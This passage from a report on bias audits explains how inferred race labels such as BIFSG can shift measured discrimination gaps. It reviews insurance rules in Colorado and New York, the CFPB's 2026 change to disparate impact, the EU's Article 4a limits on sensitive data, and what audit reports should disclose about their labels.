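The labels could change the result of this test. In Xin and colleagues' North Carolina data, 74% of the people BIFSG labelled Black were Black, as were about 11% of those it labelled white. Suppose an insurer's labels have the same error rates, and it approves Black applicants 6 percentage points less often than everyone else. If the errors are random, the measured gap is about 63% of the true one, or 3.8 points, and the insurer doesn't have to test further. The true gap would have to reach about 7.9 points before further testing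 was required.

The errors in that study were not random, and they enlarged the measured premium gap by 29%. An error of that size would turn a true approval gap of 4 points into about 5.2, which would trigger further testing. With self-reported labels, the insurer with the 6-point gap would have to investigate, but the one with the 4-point gap would not. Using BIFSG could reverse both results.

In the next step, the insurer would fit one regression without race and one with it, and compare the coefficient of each external variable. If a coefficient changes, the draft treats the variable as unfairly discriminatory and requires a remedy. The draft sets no minimum size for the change, and adding race to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little. Almost any external variable would therefore fail once an insurer reached this stage, which makes the first step more important.

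The draft also does not specify how to turn BIFSG's probabilities into the single labels that its regression needs. An insurer could choose each applicant's most likely race or set a probability cut-off, and the two rules could give different gaps.

Colorado has not adopted these rules. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued guidance in June 2026 excusing life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts the rules. The insurers must still govern and document their use of outside data.

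New York State's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 gives insurers more freedom to choose a label source. According to Katten's *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*, insurers should check for unfair discrimination against any protected group whose members they can identify from their own data or reasonably infer with "accepted statistical methodologies". An insurer could use self-reported race when available and BISG otherwise. The wording may also exclude some groups from the check, because there is no widely accepted method for inferring a trait such as religion.

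### US lending: less federal demand for inferred race

Federal regulators used inferred race in a series of car loan cases between 2013 and 2016. These cases relied on disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without good reason. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the rules on disparate impact, effective July 21. The new text states that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

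An estimated racial gap across thousands of loans is not direct evidence of intent, so the bureau now has much less use for BISG. Lenders may still need it because disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Courts may also reject the bureau's reading of the statute. A car loan model with a gap between inferred racial groups could therefore raise no objection from the bureau and still lead to a case under state law.

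### The European Union: conditions on sensitive data

EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and other sensitive traits, which makes it hard to obtain labels for an audit. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that provide or use other AI systems. For this wider group, the article permits checks for bias but does not require them.

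Article 4a allows organisations to use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access and reuse, apply strong security, keep the data from other parties, delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed the data.

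The article does not favour any label source. An inferred ethnic origin would probably also count as sensitive data, so guessing it would not avoid these conditions. An organisation that wants to ask people directly could justify the request with Kallus and colleagues' result that proxies alone usually cannot determine a gap.

Article 4a could make outside audits difficult because, read literally, it prevents an employer from sending sensitive labels to an outside auditor. New York City requires an independent auditor to do the comparison. An employer that uses the same hiring software in New York City and Europe might have to run the European test itself and show the auditor only totals.

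### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give the source and date of its group labels, the exact categories, and the question people answered or the material annotators saw. Writing only "race" is not enough, and neither is "self-reported" if one family member filled in the form for everyone. Mickel proposes a documentation sheet that also records why the developers chose their categories and how they assigned people to them. If the labels came from a model, the report should also give the model's name, the cut-off and the number of people it left out. Colorado's draft would require insurers to report the share of applicants in each estimated group, but not how accurate the estimates are.

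Where two label sources exist, the audit report should include a confusion matrix comparing them, given as counts, with separate tables for people the system failed and people it served correctly. In the airport example, measured and perceived skin tone agree for all 1,900 people the gate accepted, but disagree for 10 of the 100 it rejected. A single table would show 99.5% agreement and hide this differential error. Auditors in the EU should make these tables before they delete the underlying labels.

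The airport should publish all four gaps, one for each label source, and explain which fits the question best. An auditor who chooses the main label before seeing the results cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards. Auditors of a language model should likewise test several demographic cues.

New York City requires audits to report how many people have missing labels, but not the results for those people. Suppose hiring software selects 60 of 200 applicants who say they are Black and 160 of 400 who say they are white. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US employers commonly treat as a warning line. Another 400 applicants give no answer, and the software selects 140 of them. If half of these 400 are Black and half white, the true ratio could be 0.95, with 80 Black and 60 white applicants selected from this group, or 0.58, with 40 Black and 100 white applicants selected.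 A reader can't calculate these possible ratios without knowing that the software selected 140 of the 400 people with missing labels.
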